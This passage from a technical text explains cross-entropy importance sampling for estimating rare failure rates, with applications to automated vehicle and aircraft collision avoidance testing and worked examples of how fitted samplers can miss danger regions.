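One of the first uses was to test aircraft collision avoidance systems, which warn pilots of a possible mid-air collision and recommend a manoeuvre. According to a survey by Corso and colleagues, Kim and Kochenderfer used the cross-entropy method in 2016 to estimate the failure probability of such systems. They used an exponential family of distributions, so each refit had an explicit solution. Corso and colleagues mention selection fractions of 1% to 20% in connection with this work but do not report a speed-up.

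Also in 2016, Zhao, Lam and colleagues applied the method to cars in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*. They simulated a slower car cutting in front of a car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. Their reference distribution came from driving recorded in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The recordings contained 403,581 lane changes, and the researchers used only the 174,000 or so in which the gap between the cars was closing.

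Each lane change had three variables: the speed of the car cutting in, the distance between the cars and the time to collision. The researchers used the inverses of the last two so that dangerous cases would fall in the upper tail. A Pareto distribution fitted the inverse distance, and an exponential distribution fitted the inverse time. The sampler used exponential distributions for both and refitted their means with weighted averages, separately for low, medium and high speeds.

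The refits showed which variable mattered for each type of event. For conflicts, in which the car enters a zone reaching 30 feet behind the other car, the sampler shifted the distance and left the time to collision almost unchanged. For crashes, it shifted the time to collision and left the distance almost unchanged, because the emergency brake responds to the time to collision.

Zhao and colleagues report speed-ups of 2,770 times for conflicts, 11,700 for crashes and 18,600 for injuries, measured in miles driven. The cross-entropy method accounts for a factor of only 16 in the conflict speed-up, because plain simulation needed 5,900 lane changes to estimate the conflict rate and the fitted sampler needed 364. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from simulating only the lane changes and skipping the driving between them, which averages 7.64 miles.

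Fitting the sampler also took ten rounds of 100 lane changes. Counting them reduces the saving from a factor of 16 to about 4, or to less than 2 if each of the three speed ranges needed its own rounds. The saving is small because conflicts are not very rare. The numbers imply that they occur in about 0.7% of these lane changes.

The method saved far more when estimating crashes, which are much rarer. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, used the same driving data to estimate a crash probability of $7.4\times10^{-7}$ per lane change. They aimed to improve the reference distribution as well as the sampler. A single curve fitted to all lane changes mostly follows the ordinary ones and can be wrong in the tail, where the crashes are, so they divided the range of each variable into pieces and fitted each piece separately.

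The sampler could change both the share of each piece and the shape of the distribution within it. To approach crashes in stages, the researchers first counted any episode in which the distance or the time to collision fell below a generous limit, then tightened the limit over successive rounds. They recommend keeping the share of every piece above a minimum such as 1%, because a piece whose share reaches zero never produces another sample.

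| Runs | Plain sampling | Single curve | Piecewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the sampler | none | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| Estimating the probability | 55 million | 12,320 | 7,840 |
| Total | 55 million | 42,320 | 31,840 |

The piecewise sampler was about 7,000 times faster than plain sampling counting only the second row, and about 1,700 times faster counting the fitting runs too. Huang and colleagues calculated the figure for plain sampling from the formula instead of running 55 million simulations. All the estimates in the table have a margin of error of 20% at 80% confidence, which corresponds to a standard error of about 16%.

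### Car-following without cross-entropy

Zhao, Huang and colleagues obtained even larger factors in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016). The paper does not use the cross-entropy method to find its sampling distribution, although O'Kelly and colleagues cite it as an application of that method.

In this scenario, the leading car changes its acceleration at random every 0.3 seconds, so an episode contains over a hundred random numbers. Each follows a Gaussian distribution that depends on the car's current speed and acceleration. For each moment at which a crash could happen, the researchers calculated the most probable sequence of accelerations that would cause one. For each run, they then picked one of these moments at random and shifted the means of the Gaussians to match its sequence. Importance weights corrected the estimated failure probability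 for both changes.

Estimating the crash rate took 3,840 runs, compared with 430 million for plain sampling. For conflicts, which are more common, the number of runs fell by a factor of 328. In many of the accelerated runs, the leading car speeds up and then brakes hard. The following car accelerates to catch up and is going too fast when the braking begins.

The calculation was possible because the following car had a simple controller with known linear equations, so finding the most probable crash was a quadratic program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves. A neural network that steers from camera images has no such equations, so a sampler has to learn from simulated runs.

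### A highway test with about 500 dimensions

O'Kelly and colleagues tested driving systems of that kind. Their reference distribution had to describe how people drive, including how they react to a car that isn't in any recording. They used generative adversarial imitation learning to train neural networks to imitate drivers in public recordings of highway traffic from the US Department of Transportation. In this technique, one network drives and another estimates the probability that a given action came from the recordings. The driving network earns a higher reward the more its driving resembles the recordings.

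The researchers trained several such imitators and fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to their weights. Each set of weights drawn from this distribution produces a slightly different way of driving. In the simulations, they drew the 404 weights in the network's last layer.

Each scenario had six cars, including the one under test, on about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. Each car's starting position varied over 40 metres along the road and slightly within the lane, its speed varied between 10 and 20 metres per second, and its direction varied by up to 3.6 degrees either way. All four values followed beta distributions. The 24 values for the six cars and the 404 weights make 428 variables, though the paper gives the dimension as about 500.

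The first of the two driving policies tested relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The second used rendered camera images for steering and lidar for speed. The danger score was the lowest time to collision in the episode, measured from the centre of the tested car to the edge of another. It stays above zero even in a crash, because the cars touch before the other car's edge reaches the tested car's centre. The threshold for fitting was 0.14 seconds.

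Each importance weight is a product of one ratio for every independent variable, so with this many variables the weights easily become extreme. If 428 ratios each equal 1.02, their product is about 4,800. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore kept the sampler close to the reference distribution. They let the mean of each network weight shift by at most 0.01 and held the covariances fixed, which also kept the simulated drivers reasonably human. They kept the parameters of the beta distributions between 1.5 and 7, and at each refit they moved only 80% of the way to the new solution. For the final sample, they used the round that had produced the most dangerous runs, judged by the quantile of the scores, because this worked better than using the last round.

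For the lidar policy, the fitted sampler produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous scenarios as plain sampling, and reduced the variance of the estimated probability 2 to 16 times, depending on the threshold. For the camera policy, it produced up to 18 times as many dangerous scenarios. The sampler placed the other cars to box in the tested car, and made the cars behind it 20% faster. The other drivers also changed lanes and braked hard more often. Many of the most dangerous runs were sideswipes, partly because of the score. A car's side is nearer to its centre than its front or back, so a sideswipe gives a lower time to collision than a rear-end crash.

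The paper also claims a speed-up over road testing of 10 to 300 times the number of processors. Much of that comes from the simulator, which runs up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor.

### Choosing the selection fraction

The lidar policy ran faster in simulation, so O'Kelly and colleagues used it to tune the method. The selection fraction was the most influential setting. Smaller fractions made the sampler produce very rare events more often but required larger batches. Fractions between 1% and 20% worked well with batches of 1,000 to 5,000 runs.

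The researchers chose 1% and kept it for the camera policy without further tuning. Simulations with camera images were about 15 times slower, so they cut the fitting from 100 rounds of 5,000 runs to 20 rounds of 1,000. Batches as small as 100 gave similar behaviour. At 1%, each fit used only ten runs from a batch of 1,000 to set more than 400 parameters. The narrow limits on the search probably kept these noisy fits from doing much harm.

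### What the estimates were worth

The next table gives the estimated number of dangerous episodes per million for the lidar policy, with standard errors. The large plain sample is a check on the other estimates.

| Threshold (seconds) | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
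| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At the two lowest thresholds, the sampler's estimates have 2.5 and 4.4 times less variance than plain sampling with the same number of runs. At 0.19 seconds the ratio is 1.5, and at 0.20 seconds the sampler has no advantage. Its estimate at 0.19 seconds is about 2.5 standard errors below the estimate from the large plain sample, a bigger gap than chance would usually produce.

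This comparison does not seem to include the runs spent on fitting, which for the lidar policy numbered half a million. If plain sampling had used all 600,000 runs, its standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.6 per million, roughly half the sampler's 8.9. The fitting pays for itself only if the final sample is large enough. If the sampler reduces the variance by a factor of $r$, its final sample must contain more than

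$$n=\frac{500{,}000}{r-1}$$

runs to beat plain sampling with the same total. That is about 333,000 runs for a factor of 2.5, but only 33,000 for a factor of 16. A tester who wants dangerous scenarios to study may find the fitting worthwhile anyway.

The results for the camera policy are better. At the lowest threshold, 0.22 seconds, the sampler estimated 59 ± 18 dangerous episodes per million, compared with 113 ± 46 for plain sampling, with 50,000 final runs each. Fitting the sampler took only 20,000 more runs, and plain sampling's standard error would still have been about 39 if it had used those too. At 0.25 seconds, however, plain sampling was more precise.

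The sampler's estimate for the camera policy was lower than the estimate from plain sampling at all four thresholds, and at 0.24 seconds the gap was again about 2.5 standard errors. The four comparisons share many runs, so they are not independent. But if a sampler rarely draws some kinds of dangerous scenario, both its estimate and its standard error can be too low. A small standard error is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless a large plain sample confirms the estimate, and such a sample usually requires too many runs to be practical.

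### A sampler with readable parameters

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, describe the cross-entropy method as the standard technique for this kind of testing, but object that it gives little insight into which behaviour causes the failures. An engineer cannot tell from a list of 404 shifted network weights, for example, what the other drivers did wrong.

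Their alternative describes the driver who cuts in by three aims: keeping a safe distance, keeping a safe time to collision and making progress. For each aim, the probability of an action $a$ is proportional to

$$e^{\lambda u(a)}$$

where $u(a)$ measures how well the action serves the aim. A driver with a large positive $\lambda$ nearly always picks the best action for that aim. At zero the choice is random, and a negative value favours actions that work against the aim. The signs of the three values define eight types of driver, such as one who cuts in fast, close and with little time to spare.

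The search first looks for the type that causes the most failures and then adjusts the three values within it. The method then samples actions from the resulting distribution and corrects the estimate with the usual importance weights. On lane changes from the Michigan data, Sarkar and Czarnecki report a 33% speed-up over cross-entropy sampling and a roughly 10,000-fold speed-up over plain sampling. Someone has to choose the aims by hand, which is easier for a single manoeuvre than for traffic as a whole.

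### Work in 2025 and 2026

Engineers continue to develop the method for reliability analysis, which estimates how often a structure or component will fail. A single run may require solving partial differential equations, according to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), so engineers have a strong incentive to use fewer runs. The paper describes samplers that use mixtures of several distributions instead of a single distribution.

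Other work addresses the difficulty of adapting a sampler with many variables. Adapting all the variances and covariances of a Gaussian sampler in 428 dimensions requires estimating 91,806 values, far more than a few thousand runs can determine. O'Kelly and colleagues avoided this by leaving the covariances unchanged. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) instead uses distributions that describe the correlations with a few directions. It applies them in both the cross-entropy method and sequential importance sampling, which moves samples towards the failures with a random walk.

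Two recent testing methods described earlier take other approaches. Dietrich and colleagues model the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and Bourigault and colleagues restart language-model workflows from intermediate states.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists the cross-entropy method among the tools for validating these systems. Mid-air collisions are extremely rare. The review puts the rate in US general aviation at about one in 4 million flight hours, 160 times the rate for large jets, which implies about one in 640 million hours for the jets. The designers of a collision avoidance system calculate its performance, and other groups often evaluate it independently. Standards committees in the United States and Europe then discuss the results and agree on minimum requirements, which regulators use as the basis for approval.

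Monitoring continues after approval. It has shown that alerts from the older warning system, TCAS, sometimes conflicted with how controllers organize the airspace, and the developers of its successor, ACAS X, used the recorded data to reduce unwanted alerts. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS worked as intended. The review concludes that helicopters need a collision avoidance system too, and a version of ACAS X for them is in development.

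## When the fitted distribution misses hard contexts

The cross-entropy method refits its sampling distribution using only contexts it has already drawn. If an agent fails in two unrelated kinds of context and the early batches contain mostly one kind, each refit moves the distribution further from the other kind. In training, the agent then gets little practice on the neglected contexts. In testing, the estimated failure rate is too low, and its standard error doesn't reflect the missed failures.

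### One peak and two danger regions

Suppose a delivery drone flies in a sidewind $X$, positive when it blows from the right, that follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The drone fails when $X$ is above 3 or below −3, so each side has a probability of 0.135% and the true failure rate is 0.27%. Its flight gets steadily worse as wind from the right strengthens, but wind from the left shows no visible effect until $X$ reaches −3 and the drone suddenly fails. The sampler can move only the mean of its Gaussian, and it uses batches of 400 with a selection fraction of 20%.

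About 58% of first batches contain no failure in wind from the left. In those cases, the 80 selected contexts are the strongest winds from the right, and successive refits move the mean to about 1.40, 2.59 and 3.28. If the first batch did contain one failure in wind from the left, it would be only one of the 80 selected contexts. The first refit would then move the mean to about 1.34 instead of 1.40, and the next batch would have a 0.3% chance of containing another such failure.

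In a final sample of 10,000 runs, 61% of the winds exceed 3. The estimated failure rate is 0.135%, half the true value, with a reported relative error of 1.8%. The chance that any of these runs has a wind below −3 is about one in 600,000. If one did, its weight would be in the millions and the estimated failure probability would be in the hundreds, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The estimate is correct on average only because of these rare results, which hardly any user will ever see.

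*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its setup, the system fails when a standard Gaussian variable is above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$, and the sampler is a Gaussian centred on $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. But unless the sample size also grows exponentially, the estimate settles near the probability of right-hand failures alone, and the measured error stays modest. The underestimate is worst when $k<1$, because the missed left-hand failures are then more probable than the right-hand ones. If the drone's left-hand failures began at −2.4, the true failure rate would be 0.95%, and a sampler centred on 3.28 would give an estimate of about a seventh of that.

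The table compares other ways to spend the 10,000 runs in the original example.

| Source of the 10,000 winds | Typical estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian at 3.28 | 0.135% | 1.8% reported, 50% actual |
| 80% from that Gaussian, 20% from the reference | 0.27% | 30% |
| Half each from Gaussians at 3.28 and −3.28 | 0.27% | 1.8% |
| Reference only | 0.27% | 19% |

The winds still drawn from the reference distribution usually reveal the missed side, since 2,000 of them include 2.7 left-hand failures on average. But each of those failures has a weight of 5, which makes the estimate less precise than one from plain sampling. In about 7% of runs, the 2,000 winds include no left-hand failure, and the estimate misses that side again. The mixture of two Gaussians works far better, provided the search has found both failure regions.

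### Mixtures and wider searches

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, measured this failure on a two-dimensional problem with two danger regions. Cross-entropy with a single Gaussian found only one region and underestimated the probability by about 50%, while its reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. A mixture of two Gaussians did well.

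However, adding components does not guarantee success. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* reports results for a problem with three danger regions, one of which is easy to miss. In the hardest setting, the average estimate over 50 runs was off by 24% with three components and by 31% with six. With three components, the estimates varied by only 7% between runs, so they were consistent but inaccurate. The extra components did not help because the samples never reached the third region.

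The paper's remedy is to start the search with a heavy-tailed distribution, which draws extreme contexts more often, and gradually replace it with an ordinary mixture. The search also starts with 20 components and removes redundant ones. In the same setting, these changes reduced the error to 8% and the average number of search rounds from 3.7 to 2.2. However, the heavy tail has almost vanished by the final sample, so it helps the search find regions but offers little protection against missed ones.

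More flexible distributions can represent several regions of hard contexts at once, but they still learn from contexts that some search has already found. The generalized cross-entropy method of Botev and Kroese drops the fixed family and can build a distribution from small bumps of probability around sampled contexts. A neural generative model can learn more complicated shapes, but it needs more failures to fit and must supply the probability of each context it draws so that the tester can calculate importance weights. Arief and colleagues conclude that nonparametric and neural-network variants of importance sampling have much the same difficulty as standard cross-entropy in guaranteeing an accurate estimate.

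### Splitting and niching

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, needs no parametric family. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains that the method breaks a rare event into a chain of more frequent ones. A failure with probability one in a million might become six steps, each with probability one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the worst contexts, makes random changes to copies of them and rejects any copy that lands above the current threshold. The product of the six fractions estimates the failure probability.

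Splitting can also miss a region of hard contexts, because it follows those that look worst early on. On Arief and colleagues' two-dimensional problem, it underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%. Its samples also carry less information than the same number of independent draws, because neighbouring samples are slightly altered copies of one another.

*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) compares three methods over 100 runs each. The first, improved cross-entropy, replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth one so that every sample contributes to the fit. The second, sequential importance sampling, is closely related to splitting. The third, niching, is the paper's own method and deliberately searches for separate regions. The table gives results for a system of two masses and springs, artificially extended to 100 variables.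 The system has two danger regions, one about three times as probable as the other, and a true failure probability of about 24.8 per million.

| Method | Average estimate per million | Variation between runs | Simulations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved cross-entropy | 7.9 | 6% | 16,300 |
| Sequential importance sampling | 21 | 310% | 10,000 |
| Niching | 22 | 12% | 18,700 |

The cross-entropy method consistently gave about a third of the true value, which suggests that it usually found only the smaller region. Sequential sampling was nearly right on average, but only because occasional very high estimates offset many low ones, so the average is little help to a tester who can do only one run.

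Niching starts several searches and rejects contexts that appear to belong to a region it has already explored. To decide whether two contexts $x$ and $y$ share a region, it simulates the point halfway between them. With low returns as bad outcomes, they count as one region if

$$R\!\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right)\le\max\big(R(x),R(y)\big)$$

The midpoint between winds of −3.2 and 3.2 is calm air, where the drone flies well, so the test classifies the two failures as separate.

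Because of its extra search, niching uses more simulations than cross-entropy when there is only one region. On a financial problem with 102 variables, it used 14,300 simulations to cross-entropy's 8,200 and was no more accurate. Its default settings also stop the search after about ten starting failures. Kinnear and DiazDelaO warn that it will almost certainly underestimate the probability if the number of important regions is higher than that.

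### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, a method by Arief and colleagues, aims to estimate the failure rate without underestimating it. It assumes that if a context causes failure, every more extreme context does too. Under this assumption, a car that is safe in rain of intensity 3 and fog of intensity 2 is also safe in any lighter combination of the two.

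The method first collects safe and unsafe contexts, and an ordinary cross-entropy sampler is enough for this step. Every context milder than a known safe one is safe, and the method provisionally treats the rest as failures. This region contains all the true failures, so its probability is an upper bound on the true failure probability. A neural network then replaces the region's jagged boundary with a simpler one that still encloses all the true failures.

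An optimizer then searches the enlarged region for its dominating points, each of which is the most probable failure in its part of the region. Because the network's boundary is explicit, the optimizer can find all of these points without running more simulations. The final sampler places a Gaussian at each one. If there are too few safe contexts, the bound is loose but still valid.

Arief and colleagues tried this on a car following another whose driver randomly changes acceleration 15 times in a minute. In one setting, the jagged boundary had 5,644 dominating points and the network's boundary had 42. Cross-entropy with a single Gaussian gave a stable estimate, but a mixture of 64 Gaussians gave a higher one, which suggests that the single Gaussian had missed some crashes. With the new method, checking whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million took about 1,000 simulations and 400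 seconds. Arief and colleagues estimated that plain sampling would take 3.7 months.

The guarantee depends on the assumption about extremes. A car that crashes in moderate fog but does not drive in dense fog violates that assumption, and the supposed upper bound could then be too low.

### Unstable weights in many dimensions

A sampler can find the right region and still give poor estimates if the context has many variables. According to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015), an accurate estimate takes roughly $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the sampler from the ideal distribution. For plain sampling at a risk level of 1%, $D$ is 4.61 and $e^{D}$ is 100, which is the average number of samples needed to see a one-in-a-hundred event.

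Variables that have nothing to do with failure can increase $D$. Suppose the sampler fits the mean of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian to $k$ equally weighted failures. Chance gives the fitted mean an error with variance about $1/k$ in every irrelevant direction. By a formula in Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, an error in the mean adds half its squared length to the divergence if the sampler's variances are all 1. The required sample size therefore grows by a factor of about

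$$e^{d/(2k)}$$

With 80 failures, this factor is 1.06 for 10 variables and 12 for 400. If a few large weights reduce the effective number of failures to 20, the factor for 400 variables is about 22,000. Limiting how far the mean can move, as O'Kelly and colleagues did in their highway test, reduces this noise.

Beh and colleagues also prove that an estimate can remain inaccurate even as the number of sampled failures grows. The exact condition for accuracy is that, for a context drawn from the ideal distribution, its ideal probability divided by its probability under the sampler must become negligible compared with the sample size. The drone's sampler violates this condition badly because the sampler almost never draws the contexts that make up half of the ideal distribution.

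Fitting the variances and correlations is harder still. *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* reports that the ordinary cross-entropy method typically works up to about 10 dimensions and then deteriorates quickly. In unfavourable cases, the sample size needed to estimate the covariances grows roughly as

$$d^{\,1/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the current sampler's smallest variance in any direction. For 100 variables, this gives 10,000 samples at $\lambda=0.5$ and 100 million at $\lambda=0.25$. The formula describes a trend for large $d$, so these numbers are only a guide. The sampler narrows as it approaches the tail, which makes its next fit more difficult.

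One remedy is to adjust the variance only along a few directions and leave it at 1 elsewhere. *Optimal projection to improve parametric importance sampling in high dimension* (El Masri, Morio and Simatos, 2021) developed such a method. In *Phase transition*'s tests with 100 and 334 variables, the ordinary method failed to converge or had errors near 100%. Adjusting the variance only in the direction of the fitted mean gave satisfactory results on two of the three problems. But if two danger regions lie on opposite sides of the reference, their means cancel and the direction of the fitted mean carries no information.

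Importance sampling can work even with a large number of variables. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) attributes the difficulty to the fact that distributions tend to move further apart as dimensions are added, though not in every problem. If only three of 400 variables affect failure and the tester knows which, the sampler can leave the other 397 at their reference distribution, and their weights cancel exactly.

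### Tasks without neighbours

A Gaussian sampler that finds one dangerous wind speed also draws similar speeds more often. Some sets of tasks, such as prompts for a language model, have no obvious measure of similarity, so the sampler has to learn about each task separately.

Suppose a sampler draws a batch of 400 from 1,000 equally likely prompts. A given hard prompt has a 67% chance of not appearing in the first batch. If it doesn't appear, the categorical update sets its probability to zero, and the sampler never draws it again. Moving only part of the way to each new fit makes the probability shrink gradually instead. If each refit goes 80% of the way, a prompt that is not drawn for five rounds keeps 0.03% of its original probability.

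Drawing 20% of each batch from the reference distribution keeps the sampler from permanently losing a prompt, but recovery is slow because those 80 draws include a given prompt only about once every 13 batches. Grouping prompts by subject speeds up the search, but the sampler then cannot single out a hard prompt in an easy group. A model that predicts difficulty from a prompt's features, like the one Wen and colleagues use, can generalize between prompts, but only if those features are related to difficulty. Splitting and niching help little here because they rely on small changes to a context or on a midpoint between two contexts.

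### Contexts that no policy can solve

The sampler shifts toward contexts with low returns even when the agent has almost nothing left to learn from them, as with the violent storms in the earlier weather example. If some contexts always end with the lowest possible return, and their share of all contexts exceeds the risk level, they fill the whole tail and no policy can improve the CVaR.

Besides choosing a less extreme risk level, the user can control which contexts the sampler may use. In *Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-Based Task Sampling*, Matsumoto, Matsuba and Kujirai (2022) found that sampling low-scoring tasks intensively was not enough to make an agent robust. Their method also restricts the range of tasks and expands it during training.

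A researcher can check whether a context is solvable by training a separate policy on that context alone. If this specialist does well, the context belongs in the training set. Failure is less informative, because the context may be impossible or the training may have been poor. The check requires an extra training run for each context suspected of being unsolvable. Contexts excluded from training must still count in the final failure rate, because the finished agent will meet them in operation.

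### Checks that can reveal a miss

The most direct check is to draw episodes from the reference distribution and keep them out of the fitting. For each failure among them, the tester calculates the importance weight under the fitted sampler. A very large weight means the sampler has almost no chance of drawing that context. In the drone example, a failure at a wind of −3 has a weight of about four million. A set of 1,000 reference flights has a 74% chance of including at least one left-hand failure.

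This check takes many episodes when failures are very rare. If $n$ reference episodes contain no failure outside the region the sampler covers, the missed probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Ruling out a missed region with a probability of one in a million therefore takes about three million episodes. A partial check that needs fewer episodes uses a milder threshold, such as the worst 1% of returns, and compares the weighted estimate with a plain count. A large disagreement shows that the sampler already misses something at that level. Agreement is less informative, because a region like the drone's left side may not look dangerous at milder thresholds.

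Restarting the sampler can also expose a miss, but the restarts should begin from different distributions. In the comparison by Kinnear and DiazDelaO, the estimates from 100 cross-entropy runs varied by only 6%, and all were far too low. Starting the drone's sampler once on each side would find both groups of failures, and the midpoint test could then confirm that they are separate. With many variables, there are too many directions to try them all, so a tester might start from a much wider distribution or exclude the known region from the next search.

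Refitting with a different number of components is another test that takes little computation, because it can reuse the simulations already run. If a larger mixture gives a clearly higher failure rate, the smaller one has probably missed a region. For niching, Kinnear and DiazDelaO recommend checking the estimated number of important regions. If it is close to the maximum the settings allow, the tester should raise the limit and rerun the search.
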